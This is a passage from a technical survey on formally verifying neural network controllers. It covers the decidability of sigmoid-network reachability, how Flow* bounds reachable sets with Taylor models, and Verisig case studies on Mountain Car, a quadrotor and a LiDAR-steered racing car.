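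Ivanov and colleagues show that this translation works for any number of layers if the weights and biases are rational and the conditions on inputs and outputs are formulas of real arithmetic. Computers store trained weights as floating-point numbers, which are rational, so practically every trained sigmoid network meets the first condition.

Verification is therefore decidable if Tarski's question has a positive answer. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does, provided that Schanuel's conjecture is true. According to this conjecture from number theory, if $n$ numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then the list of those numbers and their exponentials contains at least $n$ numbers that jointly satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

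For example, take the numbers 1 and $e$, whose exponentials are $e$ and $e^e$. The only candidates for two unconnected numbers are then $e$ and $e^e$, so the conjecture implies that $e^e$ is irrational, which nobody has proved. Exponentials of exponentials also appear in a network when a second layer applies the sigmoid to the outputs of the first. If the conjecture holds, two such expressions can be equal only for an algebraic reason, and a program can search for that reason while it computes digits.

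### The theorem for one hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability without the conjecture. They assume that each input $y_j$ lies in an interval $[\alpha_j, \beta_j]$ and that the condition on the output is a formula of real arithmetic. A hidden neuron with weights $w_1, \dots, w_p$ and bias $b$ outputs

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-w_1 y_1 - \dots - w_p y_p - b)}.$$

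The proof removes the exponential function by a change of variables:

1. Write all the weights with a common denominator $d$, so that $w_j = r_j / d$ with integers $r_j$.
2. Replace each input by the new variable $x_j = \exp(-y_j / d)$. Then $\exp(-w_j y_j) = x_j^{r_j}$, and the neuron obeys $s\,(1 + e^{-b}\,x_1^{r_1} \cdots x_p^{r_p}) = 1$.
3. Replace the input intervals by $e^{-\beta_j/d} \le x_j \le e^{-\alpha_j/d}$. This is equivalent because the exponential function is monotonic.
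4. If some $r_j$ is negative, add a variable $x_j'$ with $x_j x_j' = 1$ and use the positive power $(x_j')^{-r_j}$ instead.

In the small network $d = 10$, and the result is

$$s_1\,(1 + e^{-0.1}\,x_1^3\,x_2^2) = 1, \qquad s_2\,(1 + e^{-0.2}\,x_1\,x_2^5) = 1,$$

with $e^{-0.3} \le x_1 \le e^{-0.2}$ and $e^{-0.2} \le x_2 \le e^{-0.1}$. No variable appears in an exponent any more. Only polynomials and a few fixed numbers remain.

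This works because the inputs appear only inside exponentials. In a second hidden layer, a pre-activation has the form $v_1 s_1 + v_2 s_2 + c$. We could introduce $\exp(-s_1/d)$ as another variable, but the equation for the first layer still contains $s_1$ itself. The formula would then need a constraint making one variable the exponential of the other, which brings back the exponential function.

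The same thing happens in a closed loop. Even if the controller has only one hidden layer, the plant's next state depends on $s_1$, and at the next sample the network takes exponentials of that state. The theorem therefore covers only a single evaluation of the network. Ivanov and colleagues argue that the restriction to one layer is not severe, because such networks can approximate any continuous function. That is little help in verifying an existing network with two hidden layers, like the controllers in their case studies.

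### Testing the theorem's conditions

The fixed numbers $e^{-b}$, $e^{-\alpha_j/d}$ and $e^{-\beta_j/d}$ are a problem because a formula of real arithmetic can use only rational constants directly. The theorem therefore requires their reciprocals, $e^b$, $e^{\alpha_j/d}$ and $e^{\beta_j/d}$, to be rational. But it also requires the network's parameters to be rational, and Lambert proved in the eighteenth century that $e^q$ is irrational for every nonzero rational $q$. Read literally, the theorem covers only networks whose hidden biases are all zero. It also excludes every nonzero rational input bound, and so excludes intervals such as $[2, 3]$.

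Ivanov and colleagues probably meant that only the weights and the output layer have to be rational, while the hidden biases are logarithms of rational numbers, since the theorem also states its condition as $b = \ln(b_r)$ for a rational number $b_r$. The proof is correct under this reading. Such logarithms can approximate any bias as closely as we like. For instance, $\ln 1.10517$ differs from 0.1 by less than a millionth.

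The 2019 paper calls the assumption mild because an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can satisfy it. But the altered network is a different function, so a proof about it applies to the original only if we also bound the difference between the two. In the journal paper, Ivanov and colleagues concede that the assumption "may appear contrived" and suggest widening the input intervals slightly instead. This is safer, since a proof for the wider intervals also covers the original ones. However, it doesn't change the biases unless we treat each bias as an extra input with its own narrow interval. The original problem may also be safe even if the widened one has a violation, so widening the intervals does not decide the original question.

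The original question can be decided without changing it, by a method neither paper mentions. If the biases and input bounds are rational, all the troublesome constants are integer powers of a single number $t = e^{1/D}$, for a suitable integer $D$. In the small network, $t = e^{0.1}$. Tarski's method can treat $t$ as an unknown and eliminate all the other variables, which leaves a combination of conditions such as $p(t) > 0$ and $p(t) = 0$, where each $p$ is a polynomial with integer coefficients. Lindemann's theorem of 1882 implies that $t$ is transcendental, so $p(t) = 0$ only if every coefficient of $p$ is zero. If any coefficient is nonzero, a program can compute $p(t)$ accurately enough to determine its sign. Verification is therefore decidable for every one-hidden-layer sigmoid network with rational parameters and rational input intervals, and the conditions on exponentials are unnecessary.

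### Later results on deeper networks

The translation into formulas shows only that verification is no harder than Tarski's problem. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove that the two are equivalent for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common activation function NLReLU, defined as $\tau(z) = \ln(\max(0, z) + 1)$. They credit Ivanov and colleagues with a similar technique for translating networks into formulas, and add the converse, that any algorithm that verifies all such networks would also settle every statement of real arithmetic with the exponential function.

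The converse takes some ingenuity because a trained network multiplies its variables only by fixed weights, whereas a formula can multiply two variables. Isac and colleagues recover multiplication from logarithms. A verification query can fix a neuron's output and ask which input produces it, so inverse functions are available too. For $0 < x < 1$,

$$\sigma^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \tau(x) = \ln x,$$

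because $\sigma^{-1}(x) = \ln x - \ln(1-x)$, $2\tanh^{-1}(x) = \ln(1+x) - \ln(1-x)$ and $\tau(x) = \ln(1+x)$. For $x \ge 1$ the logarithm is simply $\tau(x - 1)$. A query can then express $ab = c$ for positive numbers as $\ln a + \ln b = \ln c$, and exponentials as inverses of logarithms.

The remaining obstacle is that a verification query only tests whether suitable values exist, while a general formula can alternate "for all" and "there exists". Isac and colleagues overcome this with an earlier result by Macintyre and Wilkie, which replaces $\exp(x)$ with $\exp(1/(1+x^2))$ and lets them convert every formula into one that uses only "there exists". Bollig gives a shorter proof for a richer specification language that allows both quantifiers from the start.

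Isac and colleagues acknowledge that the proof needs NLReLU, so it does not show that verifying networks with only sigmoid and tanh neurons, the kind that Verisig handles, is as hard as Tarski's problem. Someone could find a decision procedure for those networks without settling Tarski's problem. Hankala and colleagues prove a tighter result for training. Whether any real weights bring a sigmoid network's error on given data below a threshold is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. Their proof needs only sigmoid and identity neurons, because the weights in training are unknowns that multiply other unknowns, which makes multiplication available without logarithms.

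### Deciding up to a tolerance

If the only obstacle is that the maximum may exactly equal the threshold, a small tolerance removes it. A program that computes the maximum output to within $\delta/2$ can always correctly answer either "no output exceeds $c$" or "some output exceeds $c - \delta$". For the small network and $c = 6.5$, both answers are correct if $\delta = 0.1$, because the maximum of 6.494 lies between 6.4 and 6.5. With $\delta = 0.001$, only the first is correct, so the program must give that answer, which proves safety.

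A problem is δ-decidable if it becomes decidable when all its constraints are relaxed by a positive rational $\delta$. Ivanov and colleagues point out that their encoding makes network reachability δ-decidable, because earlier work established this for hybrid systems whose dynamics are Type 2 computable. A function is Type 2 computable if a program can evaluate it to any desired accuracy given sufficiently accurate inputs, as is the case for the sigmoid. The result holds for any number of hidden layers and does not assume Schanuel's conjecture.

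The problem remains hard even with a tolerance. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) require a "yes" if some output comes within $\delta$ of a target region and a "no" if all outputs stay more than $2\delta$ away, and accept either answer in between. They prove this problem NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh networks with only six neurons per layer. Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case, so keeping the layers narrow does not guarantee a quick answer. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that reachability is undecidable in general for a ReLU network that runs repeatedly on its own output. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm show that it stays undecidable with only four neurons per layer if the number of steps has no limit.

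The tool dReach implements δ-decidability for hybrid systems, and the Verisig automaton fits its input format. In trials by Ivanov and colleagues, however, dReach could not handle more than a few dozen variables, and the network part of the Mountain Car automaton alone has 34. General-purpose SMT solvers such as z3 were not a workable alternative, because they are not optimised for nonlinear arithmetic and scale poorly on it.

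Ivanov and colleagues therefore chose Flow\*, which scales better but has no decidability guarantee. Because it overapproximates the reachable sets, it may return "unknown" even for a system that is safe by a wide margin. Whether it produces a proof depends on how tightly its Taylor models enclose those sets.

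## How Flow* bounds the reachable states

Flow\* follows a differential equation in short time steps. For each step it computes a Taylor model that contains every state the system can reach during that step.

### Taylor models and their arithmetic

Let $D$ be a box of possible values for the variables $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, such as the permitted starting states. A Taylor model of order $k$ over $D$ is a pair $(p, I)$ of a polynomial $p$ of degree at most $k$ and an interval $I$, the remainder. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan (2012), in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, say that it overapproximates a function $f$ if

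1. $p$ and $f$ have the same value and the same partial derivatives up to order $k$ at the centre of $D$, and
2. $f(x) \in p(x) + I$ for every $x$ in $D$.

A safety proof relies only on the second condition, but the first usually keeps the remainder small. For example, $1 + x + x^2/2 + x^3/6 + x^4/24$ with the remainder $[-0.0227, 0.0227]$ is a Taylor model of $e^x$ on $[-1, 1]$.

Let $B(p)$ be an interval that contains all values of $p$ on $D$. Two Taylor models over the same domain add and multiply by the rules

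$$(p_1, I_1) + (p_2, I_2) = (p_1 + p_2,\; I_1 + I_2),$$

$$(p_1, I_1) \cdot (p_2, I_2) = \big(p_1 p_2 - p_e,\; B(p_1)\,I_2 + B(p_2)\,I_1 + I_1 I_2 + B(p_e)\big).$$

Here $p_e$ is the sum of the terms of $p_1 p_2$ whose degree exceeds $k$. Moving these terms into the remainder stops the polynomial from growing with every multiplication.

The expression $g(1-g)$ from the sigmoid's differential equation shows what this gains over intervals. Suppose $g$ has the Taylor model $0.5 + 0.2x + [-0.01, 0.01]$ with $x \in [-1, 1]$, so that $g$ lies between 0.29 and 0.71. Interval arithmetic treats $g$ and $1 - g$ as unrelated and gives

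$$[0.29, 0.71] \cdot [0.29, 0.71] = [0.084, 0.504].$$

With Taylor models of order 2, the second factor is $0.5 - 0.2x + [-0.01, 0.01]$, and the product is

$$0.25 - 0.04x^2 + [-0.0141, 0.0141].$$

Its values lie between 0.196 and 0.264, while the true range is 0.206 to 0.25. The range is too wide because a Taylor model preserves dependency only in its polynomial part. The linear terms cancelled because both polynomials refer to the same $x$. The error in $1 - g$ is exactly the negative of the error in $g$, but the rule adds their effects as if they were independent.

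The same cancellation solves the problem in the background section, where a stable loop with $x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,x_k$ produced an interval about 58 wide after ten periods. If the state is a polynomial in the starting value $x_0 \in [0, 1]$, each period halves the coefficient of $x_0$, and the state after ten periods is $x_0/1024$.

Intervals still appear in the bounds $B(p)$, and their width depends on the form of the polynomial. On $[-1, 1]$, the polynomial $x - x^2$ has the range $[-2, 0.25]$. Interval arithmetic gives $[-2, 1]$ for $x - x^2$ and $[-2, 2]$ for the equivalent $x(1 - x)$. The domain has an even larger effect. In *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*, Chen (2015) multiplies two quadratic Taylor models over $[2, 4]$ and gets a remainder of width 413. When he rewrites both models in a variable that ranges over $[-1, 1]$, the remainder of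 the same product has width 23. Flow\* therefore shifts and scales its variables to $[-1, 1]$.

### One time step

For a differential equation $\dot x = F(x)$ with the starting state $x_0$, the Picard operator turns any candidate solution $g$ into a new one:

$$P(g)(x_0, t) = x_0 + \int_0^t F(g(x_0, s))\,ds.$$

The true solution is the function that $P$ leaves unchanged. Flow\* can start from the constant function $g_0 = x_0$ and apply $P$ repeatedly, dropping all terms of degree above $k$ each time. After at most $k$ rounds, the polynomial stops changing and equals the Taylor polynomial of the solution in both $x_0$ and $t$. A single polynomial thus approximates the trajectories from all starting states.

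To get a guaranteed bound on the polynomial's error, Flow\* starts with a trial remainder $I$ and applies the Picard operator to $(p, I)$ using Taylor-model arithmetic. This returns the same polynomial with a new remainder $J$. If $J \subseteq I$, the true solution lies within $p + I$ for the whole step. In an example from the 2012 paper, $\dot x = 1 + x^2$ with $x_0 \in [0, 0.5]$ and a step of 0.2, the trial remainder $I = [-1, 1]$ gives $J = [-0.6, 0.82]$, which lies inside $I$.

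The reason is that $P$ maps every function within the bounds to another function within the bounds. Chen derives the result from Schauder's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map that sends a convex, compact set into itself leaves some element of it unchanged. That element solves the differential equation, and the solution is unique. (The thesis describes the set of all continuous functions within the bounds as compact, which is not strictly true. But integration limits how steeply the new functions can rise, and a standard version of the theorem covers that case.)

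If the guess fails, Flow\* enlarges it and tries again. If it passes, applying $P$ again can shrink it further. The polynomial doesn't change between repetitions, so Chen stores the intervals that depend only on it. For a jet engine model with Taylor models of order 11, storing them reduced the running time from 313 to 47 seconds.

If the step is too long or the starting set is too large, there may be no guess that works. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan (2013) describe two remedies in *Flow\**. The user sets a maximum remainder and a range of step lengths, and the program starts with the longest step and halves it until the remainder is within the maximum. Alternatively, the program fixes the step and raises the order of the polynomials one by one. A seven-mode model of a vessel moving through a fluid took 138 seconds to run with fixed settings, 57 with adaptive steps and 32 with adaptive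 orders.

### One neuron, integrated by hand

The first neuron of the small network traced earlier has a pre-activation $z$ between 0.9 and 1.4. Its proxy $g$ starts at 0.5 and obeys $\dot g = z\,g\,(1 - g)$ until $t = 1$. Starting from $g_0 = 1/2$, the Picard operator gives

$$g_1 = \frac12 + \int_0^t z \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac12\,ds = \frac12 + \frac{tz}{4},$$

$$g_2 = \frac12 + \int_0^t z\left(\frac12 + \frac{sz}{4}\right)\left(\frac12 - \frac{sz}{4}\right)ds = \frac12 + \frac{tz}{4} - \frac{(tz)^3}{48},$$

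$$g_3 = \frac12 + \frac{tz}{4} - \frac{(tz)^3}{48} + \frac{(tz)^5}{480} - \frac{(tz)^7}{16128}.$$

The first four terms of $g_3$ agree with the Taylor series of $\sigma(tz)$. The last does not, since its true coefficient is $-17/80640$, and a further round would correct it. At $t = 1$ the polynomials have these ranges:

| Polynomial | Range at $t = 1$ for $z \in [0.9, 1.4]$ |
|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0.725 to 0.850 |
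| $g_2$ | 0.710 to 0.793 |
| $g_3$ without its last term | 0.711 to 0.804 |
| True range, $\sigma(0.9)$ to $\sigma(1.4)$ | 0.711 to 0.802 |

The range of $g_2$ misses the true values between 0.793 and 0.802, so a proof based on this polynomial alone would be invalid. To find a remainder for it, write $g_2 = \frac12 + q$ and let $e$ be the unknown error. Since $g(1-g) = \frac14 - (g - \frac12)^2$, the flow becomes

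$$z\left(\tfrac14 - q^2\right) - z\,(2qe + e^2).$$

Integrating the first part gives $g_3$, which exceeds $g_2$ by at most 0.0106. For the second part, guess $e \in [-0.1, 0.1]$. With $q \in [0, 0.293]$ and $z \le 1.4$, it lies in $[-0.096, 0.082]$, and integrating it over at most one unit of time does not widen these bounds. The new remainder is therefore

$$[-0.096,\, 0.082] + [0,\, 0.0106] \subseteq [-0.096,\, 0.093].$$

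This lies inside the guess, so the guess is valid. Repeating the calculation shrinks the remainder to about $[-0.032, 0.037]$ and no further. At $t = 1$ the computed range is then roughly 0.68 to 0.83, about 1.7 times as wide as the true range.

Most of this remainder comes from the way interval arithmetic bounds the term $-2zqe$. Since $z$ and $q$ are positive, the term always has the opposite sign to $e$ and moves the error towards zero. The interval calculation bounds the term's size but ignores this relation between the signs, so it also allows for the term increasing the error.

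Shorter steps make the remainder much smaller. The same calculation with a step of 0.5 gives a remainder within $[-0.0001, 0.0004]$ at $t = 0.5$, so the second half of the integration starts from a new Taylor model with almost no error.

### Why large pre-activations need several steps

A higher order would also reduce the error in this example, but not for every pre-activation. The series

$$\sigma(w) = \frac12 + \frac{w}{4} - \frac{w^3}{48} + \frac{w^5}{480} - \frac{17\,w^7}{80640} + \dots$$

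converges only for $|w| < \pi$. The sigmoid is smooth for all real inputs, but its denominator $1 + e^{-w}$ is zero at the complex numbers $w = \pm\pi i$, and a power series cannot converge beyond the nearest point where its function becomes infinite. At $w = 4$, where the sigmoid equals 0.982, adding one term at a time gives 0.5, 1.5, 0.17, 2.3 and −1.15. Further terms only make the swings larger.

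A neuron with pre-activation $z$ has $w = tz$, so the series is useful only up to $t = \pi/|z|$, which is about 0.31 for $z = 10$. Flow\* must stop before then and compute a new polynomial from the state it has reached. A series that starts at time $t_0$ converges within a distance of $\sqrt{t_0^2 + (\pi/z)^2}$ from $t_0$, so later steps may be somewhat longer.

The remainder check often forces shorter steps than convergence would. If the pre-activations in the example extended to 2, still well below $\pi$, no remainder would pass for $g_2$ over a full unit of time. The bound on $-2zqe$ would then be 1.33 times the guess, so every guess would lead to a larger interval.

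All neurons in a layer run on the same clock, and Flow\* integrates them together. One neuron with a large pre-activation therefore shortens the steps for the whole layer.

### From steps to a flowpipe

After a step of length $h$, Flow\* substitutes $t = h$ into the Taylor model and uses the result as the starting set for the next step. The union of the sets from all the steps, called a flowpipe, contains every trajectory over the time horizon.

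Each new polynomial takes the previous Taylor model as its input, so the composed polynomials are still functions of the original starting state. Composition raises their degree and adds terms. A polynomial of degree $k$ in $n$ variables can have up to $\binom{n+k}{k}$ terms, or 101,270 for order 4 and the 37 closed-loop variables counted earlier. Most of these terms are absent in a network mode, because each proxy depends only on its own pre-activation. Flow\* moves high-degree terms and terms smaller than a chosen threshold into the remainder.

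Within one mode this is all that happens. At each step the program must also test whether a jump is possible, which it is if the current segment of the flowpipe meets the guard. The states that satisfy the guard rarely form a Taylor model themselves. Chen and colleagues enclose them by domain contraction, which discards starting states and times that cannot lead to the guard. The 2012 paper has an example in which $x_0 \in [-1, 0.01]$, $t \in [0, 0.8]$ and

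$$x_1 = -5x_0 + x_0 t + [-0.1, 0.1], \qquad x_2 = x_0 t - t^2 + [-0.1, 0.1],$$

and the guard is $x_1 \le x_2$. The term $x_0 t$ cancels, which leaves $t^2 \le 5x_0 + 0.2$. Because $x_0$ is at most 0.01, $t$ is at most 0.5. Because $t^2$ is not negative, $x_0$ is at least −0.04. (The paper prints −0.4, a valid but much looser bound.) The same polynomials on this smaller domain enclose all the states that satisfy the guard, along with some that do not.

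To remove more of the states outside the guard, Flow\* can convert the Taylor model to a simpler shape, such as a polyhedron, intersect that shape with the guard and convert the result back. If several segments meet a guard, it can merge the intersections into one set, so that the next mode doesn't need a separate flowpipe for each. All these operations enlarge the set.

The guards in the network modes avoid most of this trouble because their condition, $t = 1$, depends only on the clock, which has the same value on every trajectory. Contraction therefore only has to restrict the time to $t = 1$ and can keep all the starting states. Guards that depend on the plant's state, such as a car reaching the edge of its track, are harder because different trajectories satisfy them at different times.

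At a jump, Flow\* applies the reset to the Taylor model. The resets between layers are weighted sums, which need only scaling and addition. In the small network, the first reset makes $z_1$ and $z_2$ polynomials in the same two inputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with no remainder apart from rounding, so the Taylor models represent the parallelogram of possible pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ exactly. After the neurons have run, the proxies are still polynomials in $y_1$ and $y_2$, but now with remainders. The output $u = 3p_1 + 5p_2$ combines the polynomials correctly, but the remainders add up. If each were 0.07 wide, as in the full-length step above, the remainder of $u$ would be $3 \cdot 0.07 + 5 \cdot 0.07 = 0.56$ wide, and the true range of $u$ is only 0.81 wide. Changing the 5 to −5 would not reduce the remainder of $u$, because remainders cannot cancel.

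Flow* checks unsafe sets the same way it checks guards. If contraction leaves no starting state or time for which a segment could meet the unsafe set, that segment is safe. If every segment is safe, the system is safe up to the chosen time horizon and number of jumps. The user must account for the network when setting both limits, because a network with $L$ layers uses $L + 2$ jumps at every control sample, including the two that connect it to the plant.

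### The wrapping effect

The system $\dot x = y$, $\dot y = -x$ rotates every point around the origin at constant speed. If the starting set is the square with corners $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, the square stands on one corner after a turn of 45 degrees. The smallest axis-aligned box that then contains it is $[-\sqrt2, \sqrt2] \times [-\sqrt2, \sqrt2]$, which has twice the area of the square.

A program that stores only boxes continues with the larger set, and the next turn doubles the area again. After eight turns, the true set is back where it started, but the box has 16 times the side length and 256 times the area. All of this growth comes from the wrapping effect, since rotation doesn't change distances.

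Shorter steps make the boxes grow more. With turns of one degree, each box is only 1.7 per cent wider than the last, but after 360 turns the side length has grown by a factor of about 480.

Taylor models largely avoid this because a polynomial can describe the rotated square directly. In the same coordinates, its points are $x = x_0\cos t + y_0\sin t$ and $y = -x_0\sin t + y_0\cos t$ with $x_0, y_0 \in [-1, 1]$. The advantage matters for systems with many variables. Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám (2015) write in *Flow\* 1.2* that tools based on boxes generally had difficulty with more than four variables. A Verisig mode for two neurons already has five: two proxies, two pre-activations and a clock.

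The remainders are still boxes, though, so they are subject to the wrapping effect. In a closed loop, the plant's motion can rotate and stretch these boxes, and every reset between layers mixes the errors of all the neurons. Remainders do not always grow, because errors shrink when trajectories move closer together. In one of Chen's examples, a single step reduces a remainder from $[-0.5, 0.5]$ to $[-0.25, 0.25]$. But large remainders make the check at the next step more likely to fail. Verisig 2.0 later used preconditioning and shrink wrapping to slow their growth.

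### What the integration costs

In 2019 Ivanov and colleagues expected Flow\* to be precise enough for useful proofs because the sigmoid's equation is only mildly nonlinear. But the analysis takes a lot of computation. Flow\* has to integrate every hidden layer from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ at every control sample, and each integration step builds polynomials and checks remainders for the whole layer. If each layer needed ten steps, a controller with two hidden layers that runs for 100 samples would take 2,000 steps, in addition to those for the plant.

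Flow* integrates the dynamics up to $t = 1$, but only the values at $t = 1$ are used, as inputs to the next layer. In the journal paper, Ivanov and colleagues identify this integration as the limit on Verisig's scalability.

Flow\* also makes no use of known properties of the sigmoid. Ivanov and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that existing tools do not exploit its monotonicity, and they expect a specialised tool to be much faster and more precise. For a single neuron, monotonicity gives the exact output range from two evaluations, $\sigma(0.9)$ and $\sigma(1.4)$ in the example above. However, the closed-loop proof also needs to know how the output depends on the plant's state, which the range does not describe. Taylor-model Verisig preserves this relation by approximating each neuron's output directly with a polynomial in its pre-activation.

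## Control tasks verified with the original encoding

Despite the computation needed to integrate every neuron, the original Verisig produced closed-loop proofs for three control tasks. Ivanov and colleagues reported the first two, a car that must climb a hill and a quadrotor that follows a flight plan, in their April 2019 conference paper. A year later they published the third, a small racing car that steers by LiDAR, together with test drives of the real car.

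### Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, the car's position $s$ and velocity $v$ change in discrete steps:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.0015\,u_k - 0.0025\cos(3 s_k).$$

The command $u_k$ lies between −1 and 1, so the engine can change the velocity by at most 0.0015 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025. The car therefore has to back up the left hill before it can climb the right one. It starts at rest between $s = -0.6$ and $s = -0.4$, and its position cannot fall below −1.2.

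Ivanov and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out commands and adjusts the network to increase a reward. The car gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses $0.1\,u_k^2$ at each step. By the usual standard, a controller solves the task if its average reward over 100 random trials is at least 90. They aimed to prove the stricter property that the reward is at least 90 from every start in the range. The network had two layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output.

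The controller's first commands vary from large negative ones at the far left of the starting range to small ones further right. A single computed set enclosing all the resulting motions would accumulate too much approximation error for a proof. Ivanov and colleagues therefore divided the range into 13 pieces, between 0.005 and 0.03 wide, and ran Verisig on each.

Verisig proved the property for 12 of the 13 pieces, taking 465 to 1,424 seconds each and about three hours in total. Pieces near the two ends of the range took longest because the car can hit the left position limit from there. Hitting the limit switches modes in the plant's automaton, so Flow\* has to follow more than one branch. In the run that Ivanov and colleagues plotted, the computed sets stayed small while the car backed up the left hill and widened once it was moving quickly downhill.

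For ten of the pieces, Verisig also proved that the car arrives within 100 steps. This alone implies the reward bound, because 100 steps can reduce the reward by at most $100 \cdot 0.1 = 10$. For the two leftmost verified pieces, the bounds were 109 and 112 steps, so the proof for those pieces also needed bounds on the size of the commands.

The piece $[-0.6, -0.59]$ failed. Ivanov and colleagues simulated the car from $s = -0.6$ and obtained a reward of 88, so the property is false for that piece, although it may hold for part of it. A reward of 88 means a loss of 12, which takes roughly 120 steps or more.

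Random testing could easily have missed this failure. The failed piece makes up 5 per cent of the range, so about five of 100 random trials would start in it, and a few rewards of 88 would barely change the average. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that few training runs started there, and suggest retraining the network with more runs that do.

### A quadrotor with eight possible commands

In the second study a quadrotor follows a planned path made of straight segments. Its state has six variables: its position relative to the moving point on the plan, along three axes, and the three corresponding velocities. The control inputs are the pitch $\theta$, the roll $\phi$ and the thrust $\tau$, which determine the accelerations

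$$\dot v_x = g\tan\theta, \qquad \dot v_y = -g\tan\phi, \qquad \dot v_z = \tau - g,$$

with $g = 9.81$ metres per second squared. Pitch and roll can range from −0.1 to 0.1 radians and thrust from 7.81 to 11.81.

The network approximates a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by optimising the predicted motion over a short horizon. For this plant the optimal controller is "bang-bang": it always sets each input to one of its two extremes. The plant has three inputs, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible commands. The network has two layers of 20 tanh neurons, followed by eight linear outputs, one for each command.

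The training method could bound how far the quadrotor strays from the plan only for individual starting points. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove a bound for a whole range of them. In their test, the quadrotor starts up to 0.05 metres from the plan along each horizontal axis and must stay within 0.32 metres of it along every axis for 30 steps, which is close enough to reach the goal without hitting the obstacles. They divided the starting square into 16 squares with sides of 0.025 metres. Verisig verified all of them, in 647 to 3,534 seconds each and about seven and a half hours in total.

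Ivanov and colleagues note that the discrete commands, not the plant's extra variables, made this task harder than Mountain Car. When a network's output is continuous, neighbouring states lead to similar commands, so one Taylor model can describe them all. With discrete commands, neighbouring states on either side of a decision boundary can lead to opposite commands.

In one example, the plant is $\dot x = u$, the control period is 0.5 seconds, and the command is −1 if $x > 0$ and +1 otherwise. From the starting set $[-0.1, 0.1]$, the states above zero move down to between −0.5 and −0.4, and the others move up to between 0.4 and 0.5. The reachable set now has two parts, and a tool has to follow both. With exact reachable sets, neither part splits again, because each returns after another period to the side of zero where it started. But if overapproximation widens the part that returns to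 $[-0.1, 0]$ into $[-0.11, 0.01]$, the set extends across zero and the tool must follow both commands again, even though no real trajectory from that part takes the command −1.

If all eight commands were possible at every step, the quadrotor would have $8^{30}$ paths over 30 steps, or about $10^{27}$. Small starting squares kept the actual number manageable because most computed sets then lay on one side of each decision boundary. Ivanov and colleagues proposed reducing the work further by skipping any set of states the tool has already verified on another path.

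A cart-pole task in the first yearly comparison of tools for such systems shows how quickly the paths can become unmanageable. In this task, a network balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) report in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* that Verisig, using a tanh network with layers of 48 and 24 neurons, proved safety for only 0.5 seconds of a 4-second scenario. It did so for only a tenth of the cart's starting position range and a tenth of its starting velocity range, and had to split that region into 100 pieces that took an average of 947 seconds each. At the same rate, the full range would take 10,000 pieces and about 110 days of computing. The other two tools, NNV and Sherlock, produced no result on this task.

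### A racing car that steers by LiDAR

In the first two studies, the network receives the plant's state directly. The racing car's network receives only distances measured by laser rays, so the automaton must also include a model of the sensor.

The car drives down a hallway and takes a right-angled turn to the right. With constant throttle, its speed $v$ approaches 2.4 metres per second. Its position changes at the rates $v\cos\theta$ and $v\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is its heading, and the heading itself obeys

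$$\dot\theta = \frac{v}{0.45}\tan\delta.$$

The network outputs the steering angle $\delta$, which ranges from −15 to 15 degrees, and the model's axles are 0.45 metres apart. Ivanov and colleagues left out the car's sideways slip because it involves an arctangent, which most hybrid-system tools do not support. This omission did not significantly change the model's predictions at these low speeds.

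Near the turn, a ray can hit any of four walls. Let $\varphi_i$ be the direction of ray $i$, which is the car's heading plus the angle of the ray relative to the car. Let $d_r$ and $d_l$ be the distances to the right and left walls of the hallway that the car is leaving, and $d_b$ and $d_t$ the distances to the near and far walls of the one it is entering. The measured length is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} d_r / \cos(90^\circ + \varphi_i) & \text{if } \varphi_i \le \theta_r \\ d_b / \cos(180^\circ + \varphi_i) & \text{if } \theta_r < \varphi_i \le -90^\circ \\ d_t / \cos(\varphi_i) & \text{if } -90^\circ < \varphi_i \le \theta_l \\ d_l / \cos(90^\circ - \varphi_i) & \text{if } \theta_l < \varphi_i, \end{cases}$$

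where $\theta_r$ and $\theta_l$ are the directions of the two corners. The sensor's range ends at 5 metres.

This model causes two difficulties. The first is that dividing by a cosine makes some rays very sensitive to the car's heading. A ray that meets a wall 0.75 metres away is 4.32 metres long at 80 degrees from the perpendicular and 4.79 metres long at 81 degrees. If the heading is uncertain by one degree, this input to the network is uncertain by almost half a metre.

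The other difficulty is branching. If the computed set of car states is large enough that a ray could pass on either side of a corner, two of the formulas apply, and Flow\* must follow a separate path for each. Every further ray near a corner can double the number of paths, so in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of rays, and a full scan has 1,081 rays.

Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 controllers, each with two hidden tanh layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Twelve used 21 rays, two used 41 and two used 61. They trained the controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its more stable successor, TD3. The reward penalised large steering angles because smooth steering is easier to verify. Each network runs ten times a second. The property to verify was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the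 middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, by which time it is roughly halfway down the next hallway.

They first divided the range into 40 pieces, each 0.5 centimetres wide. If verification failed, they reduced the width to 0.2 and then to 0.1 centimetres, and gave up if a run on the narrowest pieces took more than ten hours. The table gives the results for the controllers with 21 rays and how often each later drove the real car through the turn without hitting a wall.

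| Algorithm | Neurons per layer | Width of verified pieces | Average time per piece | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 0.2 cm | 1.1 h | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 0.5 cm | 1.6 h | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
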